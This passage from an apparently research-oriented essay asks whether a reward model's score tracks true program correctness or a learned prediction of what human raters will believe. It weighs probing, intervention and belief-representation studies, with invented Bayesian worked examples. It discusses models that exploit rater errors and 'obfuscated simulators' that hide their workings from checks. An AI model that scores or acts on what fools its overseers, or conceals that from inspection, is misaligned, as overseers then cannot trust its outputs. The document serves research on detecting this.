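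Coherence requires the state to be consistent with logic and meaning. Renaming a program's variables consistently should leave the state unchanged, and the state for a file with two required functions should be high only if it is high for each function. Researchers can test this without knowing the right answers. If a request allows only one right answer and two programs give different answers for the same input, at most one program is correct, so the state shouldn't be very high for both. A rater who sees the programs separately might well believe both are correct, so passing this test would be evidence that the state tracks correctness, but only mild evidence, because many properties other than truth are roughly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein found that a method by Burns and colleagues, which searches for truth mainly by looking for coherence, was also fragile when they added negations.

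Uniformity requires that the same way of reading the model's internal state work across subjects. A probe trained on short Python functions should also work on database queries or mathematical proofs. Without uniformity, a probe's success on programs people can check is little evidence of its success on ones they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity in language models. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein also note that researchers may achieve uniformity with better tools, for example if they learn to predict which layer holds the answer to a more complex question.

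Approval could be as uniform as correctness, so uniformity alone isn't enough to distinguish them. A better design would train the probe where raters are reliable and test it where they often make mistakes. If the state tracks correctness in the new domain, raters' errors there should not affect it.

The last standard, use, requires the model to rely on the state to produce its output. Researchers usually check this with interventions such as patching. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true and replaced activations that seemed to represent truth with ones that seemed to represent falsehood. Systematically worse answers after such a change are evidence that the model was using the state. In a chatbot, the effect of changing a belief can be hard to predict, because an honest system and a deceptive one would act differently on the same belief. The effect is easier to predict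 in a reward model, because it produces one number. If the model uses a correctness state, pushing that state towards "buggy" should lower the score.

However, a lower score would be compatible with both hypotheses. A network that predicts what raters believe might first estimate whether the program is correct, since a correct program is more likely to convince them. Changing that estimate would then change the predicted belief, and so the score. To separate the hypotheses, an experiment has to change the network's estimate of correctness while holding its prediction of rater belief fixed.

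### When a finding favours one hypothesis

A finding is evidence for the quality hypothesis over the rater-belief hypothesis only if it is more probable under the quality hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* calls this principle the law of likelihood. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the strength of the evidence, so a finding with probabilities of 0.008 and 0.001 is as strong as one with 0.8 and 0.1.

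To update on a finding, we multiply the odds by this ratio:

odds after the finding = odds before × P(finding | quality) / P(finding | rater belief)

The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose that the odds start at 1:4 for quality, which is a probability of 20%, because training rewards agreement with raters. Researchers then make two findings about a reward model:

- Correctness is decodable from the activations. This has a probability of 0.95 on the quality hypothesis and 0.90 on the rater-belief hypothesis.
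- Changing the correctness state with rater belief held fixed moves the score. This has a probability of 0.8 on the quality hypothesis and 0.1 on the rater-belief hypothesis.

| Evidence so far | Latest ratio | Odds for quality | Probability of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0.25 | 20% |
| correctness is decodable | 1.06 | 0.26 | 21% |
| changing it also moves the score | 8 | 2.11 | 68% |

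Nearly all of the increase in probability comes from the second finding, which would have raised it to 67% by itself. Decodability adds so little because we would expect it on either hypothesis. Information about correctness helps a network predict raters, and pretraining may have produced the decodable state anyway. Decodability could also arise by chance. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property increases as models grow. It would take 39 independent findings as weak as decodability to match the second finding.

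If correctness were not decodable, the ratio would be 0.05/0.10, and the probability that the reward model tracks quality would fall from 20% to 11%. On these numbers, failing to decode correctness is therefore stronger evidence than succeeding. If correctness were decodable but changing it did not move the score, the probability would fall to about 6%.

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the findings are independent given each hypothesis, meaning that once we know which hypothesis is true, learning that correctness is decodable doesn't change the probability that the intervention will move the score. This is unlikely to be exactly right, since researchers can hardly change a state they can't find. If the second finding guaranteed the first, decodability would add nothing and the answer would be 67%, so this kind of dependence matters little here. A shared flaw would be more serious. If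 the correct programs in both experiments also had better explanations, what looked like a correctness state might be a persuasiveness state, and both findings would be misleading for the same reason.

It is also hard to say what the probabilities should be. Some statisticians, known as likelihoodists, accept likelihood ratios only when each hypothesis gives a precise probability for the data. The claim that a coin lands heads more than 65% of the time doesn't meet this requirement, because it leaves the exact rate open. The quality hypothesis is similarly vague, since it covers many possible networks in which a correctness state could affect the score in different ways. Likelihoodists would also leave the starting odds to the reader. The combined ratio in the example is 8.4, so someone who began at even odds would end at 89%.

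The calculation also includes only two hypotheses, although a score can depend on both quality and predicted rater belief, or on surface cues. A ratio of 8 favours quality over rater belief, but surface cues might explain the finding better than either.

The 0.1 is the most fragile number because it depends on the experiment holding rater belief fixed. If the intervention also changed the network's prediction of what raters would believe, the score would probably change even if the rater-belief hypothesis were true. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 would lower the final answer from 68% to 30%.

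## Correctness that can be read from activations

Decodability is much easier to obtain than the other finding in that example. Most published work on it studies ordinary language models, but the methods also apply to reward models, and many of the results probably do too.

### Training and testing a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a reward model's activations distinguish correct programs from buggy ones. They collect 2,000 requests, each with one correct and one buggy program, and run every program through the model together with its explanation. From each run they save the activations h at one layer and one token, with a label of 1 for correct or 0 for buggy.

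The simplest probe compares averages. If μ₁ is the average of h over the correct programs and μ₀ is the average over the buggy ones, then

v = μ₁ − μ₀ and s = v·h,

and a higher s means that a program looks more like the correct ones. Imagine activations of only two numbers, with μ₁ = (2, 1) and μ₀ = (0, 1). Then v = (2, 0), so the probe ignores the second number, whose average is the same in both groups. A logistic probe instead learns its weights u and a constant c:

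P(Y = 1 | h) = σ(u·h + c).

Training adjusts u and c to raise the probability of the right labels, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe's formula is almost the same as the formula for the reward score. A reward direction is in effect a probe that developers fitted to raters' choices rather than to correctness. They usually adjust the layers below it at the same time.

The researchers then test the probe on requests held out of training, and preferably also on a different kind of task. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen correct program above a randomly chosen buggy one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect probe gets 1.

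How well a probe works depends on which layer and token it reads. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, found little signal in early layers, and their probes generalised better from middle layers than from late ones. They therefore used the earliest layer that beat chance by at least 95% of the best layer's margin. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work in which the signals of truth were mainly in the exact tokens of the answer. In a program, the clearest sign of a bug might be at the faulty line and might not reach the final token, where the reward model computes its score.

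### Floors and ceilings

A high AUROC can have several uninteresting explanations. A flexible probe may learn the task from its training labels. To check for this, researchers can train the same probe on random labels, with all programs written for the same request sharing one label. If the probe then predicts the labels of further programs for those requests, it can memorise requests, and its success on the real labels means less. Researchers can also run the probe on an untrained network. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites evidence that probes can be accurate even on networks with random weights.

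The text may also give the answer away. Garg proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is what a simple description of the input already predicts, and the ceiling is what the full input could predict. The gap between them is the headroom, and the useful number is

share of headroom recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For a program and a precise request, the highest possible accuracy is 100%, because the text determines whether the program is correct. If a classifier that only counts short sequences of words and characters gets 75% right and the probe gets 90%, the probe closes 60% of the gap between the classifier's accuracy and 100%.

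Garg made this comparison for several published probes, including Marks and Tegmark's probes for true and false statements. On most of their datasets, a text-only classifier scored near chance. On two datasets of number comparisons it scored 0.97 to 0.99, so a probe trained and tested on those gives very little evidence that it detects more than wording. But when trained on the number comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, a text-only classifier scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97. The probes closed 94% of the gap between the text-only score and a perfect score, which wording can hardly explain. Another set of probes seemed to detect a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier given only the text of the conversations scored 0.92 to 0.98.

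Question difficulty is another confound when the probe predicts whether a model's own answer is right. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved on predictions from prompt features by about three percentage points at most, which was within the noise. The paper notes that correctness is a relation between an output and the world, which a model need not represent. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result early in a model's reasoning, before it has committed to an answer. With question difficulty in the baseline, activations added little across questions, but they still separated two answers to the same question. A reward model also compares outputs for the same request, so the second comparison is more relevant, which is a good reason to build the dataset from pairs.

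### Networks trained to give wrong answers

A probe for correctness would be most useful in a reward model whose score is wrong, so it matters whether a network still represents the right answer after being trained to give a different one. Mallen and colleagues tested this in 2023 by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 datasets, which gave 96 "quirky" models. The training labels were correct when the prompt contained the name Alice and systematically wrong when it contained the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, Bob's labels counted a sum as true only if its first digit was one too high, as in 31 + 25 = 66.

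The probes were trained only on Alice's prompts, where the right answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned to track either. Bob's prompts separate the two, much as persuasive but buggy programs separate quality from rater belief. The best method, a logistic probe that compared the activations for the two possible answers, recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. The low end of that gap was the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's contexts, and the high end was that of a probe trained on the true labels in Alice's contexts.

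A harder test trained the probes on Alice's easiest quarter of questions and applied them to Bob's hardest quarter. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. The difference-of-means probe recovered 69%. In late layers, however, probes sometimes followed the model's output instead of the right answer.

This is encouraging, but half of the fine-tuning in these experiments rewarded correct answers, so the quirky models' training itself favored keeping a representation of them. A reward model gets no separate set of correct labels for the cases that raters misjudge. The fine-tuning method also made some difference. When Mallen and colleagues updated all the weights instead of training a small add-on, the share recovered by the best probe on the harder test fell from 76% to 69% (excluding the largest model). The experiments therefore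 show that a model can still represent the right answer after training on wrong ones, but they don't show that reward models do.

### Probes without labels

All of these probes need correct labels, which are unavailable for outputs that nobody can check. Burns and colleagues' method, mentioned earlier as a search for coherence, was an attempt to do without them. The network reads each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and the probe assigns the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻. Training lowers

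L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. The second discourages the probe from answering 0.5 to everything.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that this loss doesn't single out knowledge. If f is any property of the questions with value 0 or 1, a probe with p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f makes the first term (f − f)² = 0. The second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is zero. The probe therefore reaches the lowest possible loss whether f is the right answer or the presence of some irrelevant word.

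Their experiments show that this happens in practice. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and the unsupervised methods largely sorted the prompts by that word and classified the reviews no better than chance. When they inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the methods found her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt only explained that Alice always gets questions about companies wrong. Almost half of the probes trained with Burns and colleagues' method then predicted her wrong answers, and these probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights. Logistic probes trained on correct labels worked well in all three experiments.

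Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the second experiment might have registered only whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer, rather than representing anyone's opinion. Either way, an unsupervised search finds whatever is most prominent. If a reward model has a variable for the rater's belief, it could easily be more prominent than correctness, because training rewards its use.

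### How far truth directions transfer

A probe used on outputs that people can't check has to work outside its training data. Garg's reanalysis suggests that it sometimes does, at least for short factual statements. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found less favourable results in *Correctness Is a Direction*. Using 50 questions per task, they computed the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The resulting directions for science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were close to right angles to one another. Most of the cosines were below 0.17 and none was above about 0.31, where 1 would mean the same direction. They concluded that language models have several independent representations of correctness.

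Some of their other results cast doubt on this conclusion. In the smaller Qwen model, the science and biology directions were nearly at right angles, yet the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20.4 percentage points over a baseline that used the model's own probabilities. The biology direction itself did not improve it. The researchers attribute this to the small, noisy sets of examples for the biology direction, with only 10 to 30 per subject. Such noise also pushes cosines towards zero, so part of the apparent independence is probably estimation error.

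Other transfer failures look more serious. The science direction lowered accuracy at choosing sensible sentence endings by 11 to 27 points. It also failed to pick out the best of several freely written answers to trivia questions, which the researchers attribute to the difference in format. A probe trained on short functions may fail on long programs for the same reason.

The choice of contrast also affects what a direction represents. When Armstrong and colleagues subtracted the activations for a question with no answer, instead of those for wrong answers, the resulting direction mostly tracked whether an answer was present. In the Gemma model, accuracy on science questions was 27.6% with this direction and 66.5% with the one based on wrong answers. The largest gains came on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where directions trained on the same benchmark chose the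 right answer 72 to 81% of the time. According to the researchers, confident answers to these questions are systematically wrong. A direction that tracked only a cautious tone might therefore also do well, and a probe trained on such data and applied to a reward model could measure how unpersuasive an answer is.

The labels "correct" and "buggy" are often not enough, because a request may leave open whether a program is correct, as with many of the code changes that Shen and colleagues used. A probe with only these two labels still gives such a program a score, but the score doesn't show that the program's correctness is unclear. Researchers could add a third class for unclear cases, or at least check where they fall relative to the clear ones.

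### Whether activations hold more than the output

Armstrong and colleagues argue that hidden states contain more information about correctness than the model's output uses. In their test of single answers to science questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, against 0.578 for the probability the model assigned to the answer. But that probability is only one way to get a verdict from a model, so the comparison doesn't establish that the output contains less information than the activations.

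*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) casts doubt on many claims that correctness can be read from activations. For answers that models generate themselves, ten simple features of the visible text matched or beat probes on hidden states. The paper also reports that rough correctness labels can create a false signal that survives transfer tests. To rule out cues in the text, it uses a task in which an ant moves around a grid and the model judges a proposed final position. The proposed position alone scored exactly 0.5, which is chance. On short paths, the probe scored 0.70 and the model's own verdict 0.59, so the activations contained information that the verdict missed. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.58 and 0.54, and the paper reports essentially no hidden information.

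A probe can also track the answer a model has committed to instead of the truth. In *Not One Belief*, the output of a fixed probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed with whichever answer the model kept during a conversation. In a reward model, a "correctness" probe could similarly track the model's score. Researchers should therefore report how well the score separates correct from buggy programs, and check whether the probe does any better.

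### Probes on reward models

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark that evaluates reward models with probes. They kept each reward model's weights fixed and trained a linear classifier on its last-layer activations at the end of the output for each of six properties: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In the main results for the two-class version, accuracy on correctness ranged from 64.7 to 74.5% for the reward models, and from 58.8 to 69.4% for five baselines built on general-purpose language models. The gain from reward training is hard to estimate, because the paper also describes the baselines as having had some training on preference data.

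These figures measure how well the probe predicts annotators' judgements of correctness, which are closer to b than to Y. Annotators rated responses from 0 to 4, with 3 and 4 counting as correct. If an annotator missed a mistake, the label contains the same error, and the probe gets credit for reproducing it. The labels also don't separate partly correct responses from wrong ones, because a rating of 2, for a response that mixes correct and incorrect information, counts as incorrect.

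Some of the scores may not reflect the activations. Two reward models built on different language models scored exactly 74.5% on correctness, and five scored exactly 90.9% on complexity. About 87% of the training examples for complexity have the label "basic", so a classifier that always gave that answer could do about as well. On the three-class version, four models scored between 27 and 29% on correctness, below the 33% expected from guessing. Classifiers that always give the same answer would explain these results. Reporting the accuracy of the best constant answer as a baseline would show whether this explanation is right.

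Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models and used each to train an assistant. For each property, the probe's accuracy correlated above 0.8 with how often the resulting assistant won comparisons. MRMBench therefore seems to measure something of practical value. But GPT-4 judged the comparisons, so an assistant could win by being correct or by seeming correct to GPT-4.

To help distinguish the two hypotheses, a probe needs labels from a source other than raters, such as test suites for programs or proof checkers for mathematics. Earlier layers should be probed as well as the last. Huo and colleagues got the best results from the last layer in the two models they examined layer by layer, but their labels were ratings, so this may be weak evidence of where correctness itself is easiest to read.

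### What a reward model keeps from pretraining

Even if a pretrained language model encodes much about truth, training on raters' choices could remove it. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, provide some indirect evidence that what a model learns in pretraining can survive such training. They gave ten leading reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and ranked the possible one-word answers by score. Models built on Google's Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love", while those built on Meta's Llama put relatively more weight on words about achievement and independence, such as "freedom". One developer had trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma model's top answers were variations of "Love", and the Llama model's were variations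 of "Freedom". The base models' word probabilities differed in the same way.

To see how long such differences last, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from a Llama and a Gemma base, with identical data and settings. When they trained on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early and stopped changing about a third of the way through. Reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Models built on a third base, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000.

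These experiments tested values by measuring scores, so they don't directly show whether activations represent correctness. But if a base model's preferences among single words can survive training on tens of thousands of comparisons, its representation of correctness probably can too. Raters mostly prefer correct programs, so a correctness signal would help the reward model predict their choices, whereas a preference for "freedom" had no obvious use in training.

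### Reading a success and a failure

These results explain why the earlier example gave decodability a probability of 0.95 on the quality hypothesis and 0.90 on the rater-belief hypothesis. The score formula, w·h + b, also implies that researchers who look for a correctness direction in the last layer should find one on either hypothesis. If the score follows the network's estimate of quality, w is itself a linear probe for correctness wherever that estimate is reasonably accurate. If the score follows rater belief, w still works as a probe because raters are usually right.

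A better floor for a reward model is therefore the accuracy of rater belief. If raters are right about 90% of programs, a probe that had learned only their judgement would also be right about 90%. If the network can in principle reach 96%, a probe that reaches 93% recovers half of the difference, which would show that the activations contain information about correctness that raters lack. This would be only modest evidence for the quality hypothesis, because a network whose score follows rater belief could hold the same information without using it in the score.

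A failure to decode correctness is more informative, but only if the probe would have found the signal had it been there. The earlier drop from 20% to 11% assumed a probe that never misses. If the probe instead misses 40% of the signals that are present, the probability of a failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43 on the quality hypothesis and 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.4 = 0.46 on the rater-belief hypothesis. A failure then lowers the probability of the quality hypothesis only from 20% to 19%.

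Researchers can make misses less likely by using more examples and trying several layers and tokens. They should also run the same probe on the base model. If it fails there too, the programs may be too hard for the network. A reward model can't track correctness on such programs, but it might still track its own uninformative estimate, so the failure doesn't count against the quality hypothesis as defined here. If the probe works on the base model but fails on the reward model, training on raters' choices has removed the signal or changed its form. Retraining the probe on the reward model's activations would handle the simplest changes of form. If the retrained probe still failed at every layer, including the last, the score would be very unlikely to track correctness on those programs.

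## Features that stand for the rater's beliefs

Researchers would want to look for more than correctness in a reward model's internals. Under the rater-belief hypothesis, the network may also compute what a rater would notice, know or believe about an output. A rater-model feature is an internal variable that represents any of these.

### What such a feature would have to do

A feature that represents the rater's beliefs has to respond to whatever shapes the rater's verdict. For the program that skips pairs of equal values, the feature should be high if the rater reads only a tidy walk-through, and low if the rater also sees a failing test. It also has to predict the rater's wrong verdicts, because a feature that predicts only accurate ones could represent correctness instead.

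Other variables can resemble a feature for the rater's beliefs. The user who asked for the program has beliefs too, and a score that rises when an answer repeats the user's mistake may depend only on those. To distinguish the user's beliefs from the rater's, researchers could write requests in which the user is wrong about equal values but the rater's instructions are right. A network might also represent how an average reader would react, which it could learn from ordinary text, but a rater with a test suite and an hour to check the answer differs from an average reader. Finally, a variable that represents one annotator's preference for short answers represents a taste, not a belief.

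### Searching with the program example

A probe trained to predict the rater's belief, B, from the activations needs a sample with equal numbers of all four combinations of B and correctness, Y, say 250 programs of each. Correctness then predicts B only half the time, so a probe that does better must be using something else. If the sample contained only programs that raters misjudged, B would always be the opposite of Y, and a probe could predict B perfectly by detecting bugs and reversing the answer. In an ordinary sample, a correctness probe would predict most of the raters' verdicts because raters are usually right.

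That something could be the explanation's confident tone. To rule this out, researchers can keep the request, program and explanation fixed and change only a description of the rater. A feature that stands for the rater's beliefs should then behave as follows.

| Program | Rater is an expert with an hour and a test suite | Rater is a student with two minutes who can't run code |
|---|---|---|
| correct | high | high |
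| subtle bug, persuasive explanation | **low** | **high** |
| obvious bug | low | low |

A correctness feature should not change between the columns. Since any added text changes the activations somewhat, the experiment also needs descriptions that shouldn't matter, such as "the rater is an expert cook."

A standard reward model is given no information about who the rater is. It is trained on one pool of raters, whose expertise is roughly constant, so it may represent what they would believe and still ignore a sentence describing a different rater. The nearest published test suggests that this is a real problem. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared the scores of seven open reward models with the survey answers of different demographic groups, and found no evidence that prompting the models to adopt a group's perspective removed their existing biases. The survey covered social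 and political opinions, so the experiment tested taste rather than beliefs that an output is correct. Still, if a reward model ignores a description of its rater, that is only weak evidence about whether it predicts rater belief. A better but more expensive experiment would train two reward models from the same base on the same pairs, one with labels from students and the other with labels from experts, and look for features that differ.

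### Other agents' beliefs in language models

Reward models start as language models, and there is good evidence that language models represent what other agents believe. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one about Noor, a barista who fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees the swap or doesn't. They followed each version with a statement that the pitcher contains almond milk or a statement that it contains oat milk. So whether the statement is true and whether Noor believes it vary independently, as Y and B do in the balanced sample above.

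They trained a probe on every attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Many heads carried information about whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Pushing selected heads towards "Noor believes this and it is false" raised the model's accuracy on questions about false beliefs from 33 to 66%, but lowered its accuracy on true beliefs from 95 to 85%. The same intervention worked less well on a DeepSeek model. Accuracy on false beliefs rose from 47 to 74%, but the share of stories for which the model got both versions right rose only from 37 to 38%, so the intervention mostly replaced one kind of error with another.

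According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model's representations of someone's beliefs improve with model size and instruction tuning, but they change with prompt details that shouldn't matter, while its representations of the facts are fairly stable. A probe for rater belief might therefore work on one wording of a request and fail on another.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes the most useful experiment to adapt for testing how a reward model represents what a rater can see. In its stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink, and the text states whether one can observe the other. If Bob can't see what Carla does, the right answer to what he believes her container holds is "unknown". The researchers took activations at the sentence about visibility from a story in which Bob could see and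 copied them into one in which he couldn't. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, this changed the answer from "unknown" to the name of the drink when the copied activations came from roughly layers 10 to 23. From about layer 31, copying activations at the question and answer tokens had the same effect. In the layers between, the answer changed only when the researchers copied both sets of activations. They infer that the network marks the visibility sentence and later retrieves that mark to work out what Bob saw. One could run the same experiment on a reward model with a sentence that says whether the rater can run the code.

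Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, give a reason to expect that a single "belief feature" will be hard to find. They studied sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." One small part of the activations holds a colour, and another, at the end of the question, selects whether the network answers with Anna's colour or the real one. The part that holds the colour does not mark it as belief or reality. An intervention trained to change answers about one kept 89 to 95% of its effect on answers about the other. If reward models work similarly, a probe may find a verdict such as "works" without revealing whether it is the network's own estimate or its prediction of the rater's. A reward model's input also contains no question asking for one or the other. Training could have built that choice into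 the weights, leaving no variable for an experiment to change.

A feature that responds to false beliefs may also respond to other kinds of outdated information. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) identified attention heads in a Qwen model that respond when a character's belief no longer matches the world. Largely the same heads responded to an out-of-date photograph and to a Python variable that keeps an old value after the original list changes. Across all heads, the effects for beliefs and for code were correlated at 0.90. A steering direction derived from photographs changed answers about beliefs slightly more than one derived from beliefs did. The overlap was incomplete, since belief directions had only 36% of the effect of code directions on code prompts, and the researchers do not rule out additional mechanisms specific to beliefs.

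In the program example, heads of this kind could respond to a bug in which a variable fails to update, or to a comment that no longer matches the code, and be mistaken for a feature that represents the rater's false belief. The sample should therefore include such mismatches in programs that would fool nobody.

### What people believed in Darwin's time

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested general knowledge rather than facts supplied by the text, as in the stories about milk and cups. For each of 15 historical personas, they generated 240 statements that are false today. The persona would have accepted 120 of them, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and rejected the other 120, which covered similar topics. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, a probe separated the two kinds with 95.2% accuracy.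 The cosine between the probe's direction and the model's truth direction was −0.003, compared with a typical magnitude of about 0.023 for two random directions. The truth probe gave both kinds low average scores, −1.10 and −0.97, compared with +0.41 for true statements that the persona would have accepted.

At least in this model, then, one can read "people believed this" separately from "this is true". A similar separation in a reward model would make it easier to change one estimate without changing the other. But the design pushes the cosine towards zero, because every statement used for the era probe was false and the probe had no difference in truth to learn. The prompts used to generate the statements also asked for superseded theories in one case and included fabricated historical claims in the other, so wording could account for some of the accuracy. Predicting a rater's beliefs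 is also a different task, because books record what Victorians believed about the aether but not whether a rater will miss a bug in a new program.

The same study came close to changing the rater while keeping the output fixed. When a system prompt assigned a persona, truth-probe scores fell for both kinds of false statement, but for all 15 personas they fell less for statements the persona would have endorsed. The researchers also supplied facts as examples instead of a system prompt. In the Llama model, the difference between the two falls was 0.88 with biographical facts about the persona, but it was still 0.67 with facts about other personas and 0.33 with neutral encyclopedia-style facts. Most of the effect in that model therefore did not depend on whose beliefs were at issue. In a smaller Qwen model, only facts about the matching persona produced a positive difference.

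Sturgeon and colleagues also fine-tuned models to speak as the personas. They measured the effect on a scale where 0 is the average truth-probe score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. Training on 300 answers in character raised the scores of the persona's false beliefs by only 0.05. A more intensive character-training procedure raised them by 0.12 and also changed the truth direction considerably. The new direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.82 after the lighter training. Apparently a network can learn to give somebody else's verdicts while its representation of truth stays almost intact, but how much of it survives depends on the training. A reward model may be trained on a hundred thousand comparisons or more, so the result from 300 answers may not carry over.

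### What reward models retain about raters

No published study appears to have isolated a rater-belief variable in a production reward model. The closest work on reward models measures what they memorise about their training data. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two preference datasets, with each comparison present in 20 subsets. They calculated a memorisation score for each comparison by taking the average probability that models trained on it gave to the rater's choice and subtracting the average for models not trained on it. They then tested which properties of the outputs and raters predicted these scores.

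In one dataset, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models associated the style of particular language models with approval, and memorised the exceptions. In the other dataset, traits of the raters were the second strongest predictor, mainly because the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by raters with no more than secondary education. Nearly all of these raters joined in a second round of recruitment, so the reward models may have learned something about that round instead of education.

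The reward models received no information about the raters except the conversations and the choices, so they must have inferred these traits, or something correlated with them, from the text. But the raters had written the prompts themselves, so the experiment can't separate a model of the rater from a model of the user. It also measured scores, not activations, and the traits that matter here could affect taste as easily as belief. The study's other main result may be more telling. Features of the text such as compliance, length and tone, together with the metadata, explained 52% of the variation in performance on unseen comparisons in one dataset and 38% in the other, so reward models can apparently perform fairly well using simple cues.

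### Structural signs of a human simulator

Researchers could also look for the general form of the computation instead of a particular feature. Christiano and colleagues considered several ways a human simulator might differ from a direct translator, hoping that training could penalise the simulator for those differences. They then looked for a counterexample to each.

A simulator should be more complex than a translator, because it has to contain a description of how people reason, while a translator only has to find each human concept in the predictor. The very large predictor mentioned earlier is a counterexample. If it represents a room as atoms or fields, the translator needs a complicated function even to count the people in the room.

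Extra computation is a slightly better sign of a simulator, which has to work through a person's reasoning for each question, whereas the translator can reuse results that the predictor has already computed. This sign fails when the training set has only easy questions, because simulating a person then takes a small, constant amount of computation, while translation takes more as the predictor grows. Christiano and colleagues find this case more hopeful than their earlier ones, because well-chosen hard questions might give the translator a lasting advantage.

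They also suggested looking at which of the predictor's variables the reporter uses. A translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a thief takes the diamond, while a simulator needs the predicted video, which comes last, or "downstream". However, suppose a thief first hacks the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is hacked, people are sure to believe the diamond is safe, but whether the thief will take it isn't yet settled. A simulator could therefore answer before a translator.

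This last sign is probably reversed in reward models. The counterpart of the video is the program and its explanation, which the network takes as input rather than producing at the end. Judging tone probably takes less computation than tracing the code, so a score that follows rater belief might rely on earlier layers than one that follows quality.

Entrants to a competition run by the Alignment Research Center proposed checking more directly, by seeing how easily one can adapt the reporter to predict other things about people, such as how uncertain they are. For a reward model, one could measure how little extra training it needs to predict which lines raters will look at or how confident they will be. The check could miss an obfuscated simulator, which gives the same answers but has workings that nobody can reuse for another task. This matters most if developers train against the sign,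 since that would reward hiding it. Ordinary reward training doesn't reward hiding it, so the check may still be useful on a finished model. Like the other counterexamples, this one shows only that a sign can fail, because any possible failure counts under this method, however unlikely.

### Why presence and absence are both weak evidence

A rater-model feature, like a decodable correctness signal, could be left over from pretraining and have no effect on the score. Suppose, again with invented probabilities, that the quality hypothesis starts at 20%, and that researchers would find such a feature with probability 0.7 under that hypothesis and 0.8 under the rater-belief hypothesis. Finding one lowers the probability of the quality hypothesis only to 18%. Suppose instead that researchers change the feature while holding the network's estimate of correctness fixed, and the score moves. If that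 result has a probability of 0.05 under the quality hypothesis and 0.5 under the rater-belief hypothesis, the probability of the quality hypothesis falls from 20% to about 2%.

Failing to find a feature is also weak evidence, but for a different reason. A network can reproduce raters' errors without representing a rater. It might raise the score slightly for each of a tidy walk-through, familiar function names and comments on every line, and be wrong about roughly the same programs as the raters. Research on children's understanding of minds has a similar problem. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) notes that a child can predict where someone will look for a moved marble from the rule that people look for things where they last saw them, without attributing any belief.

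Given the numbers above, finding no feature that stands for the rater's beliefs would raise the probability of the quality hypothesis from 20% to 27% if the search never missed one. If the search missed 60% of the features that exist, the probability would rise only to 21%.

Scattered shortcuts also make a positive result hard to interpret. A probe for B can predict the raters' verdicts well by adding the shortcuts together, even if nothing in the network represents a rater. One way to check is to train the probe on programs that fooled raters through their tone and test it on programs that fooled them because they didn't know some rule of the language. The probe should work on both sets if it has found a variable that represents belief, but should fail on the second if it only adds up shortcuts for tone. Only a belief variable is likely to also predict raters' mistakes about unfamiliar outputs.

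### Using the rater's beliefs to correct feedback

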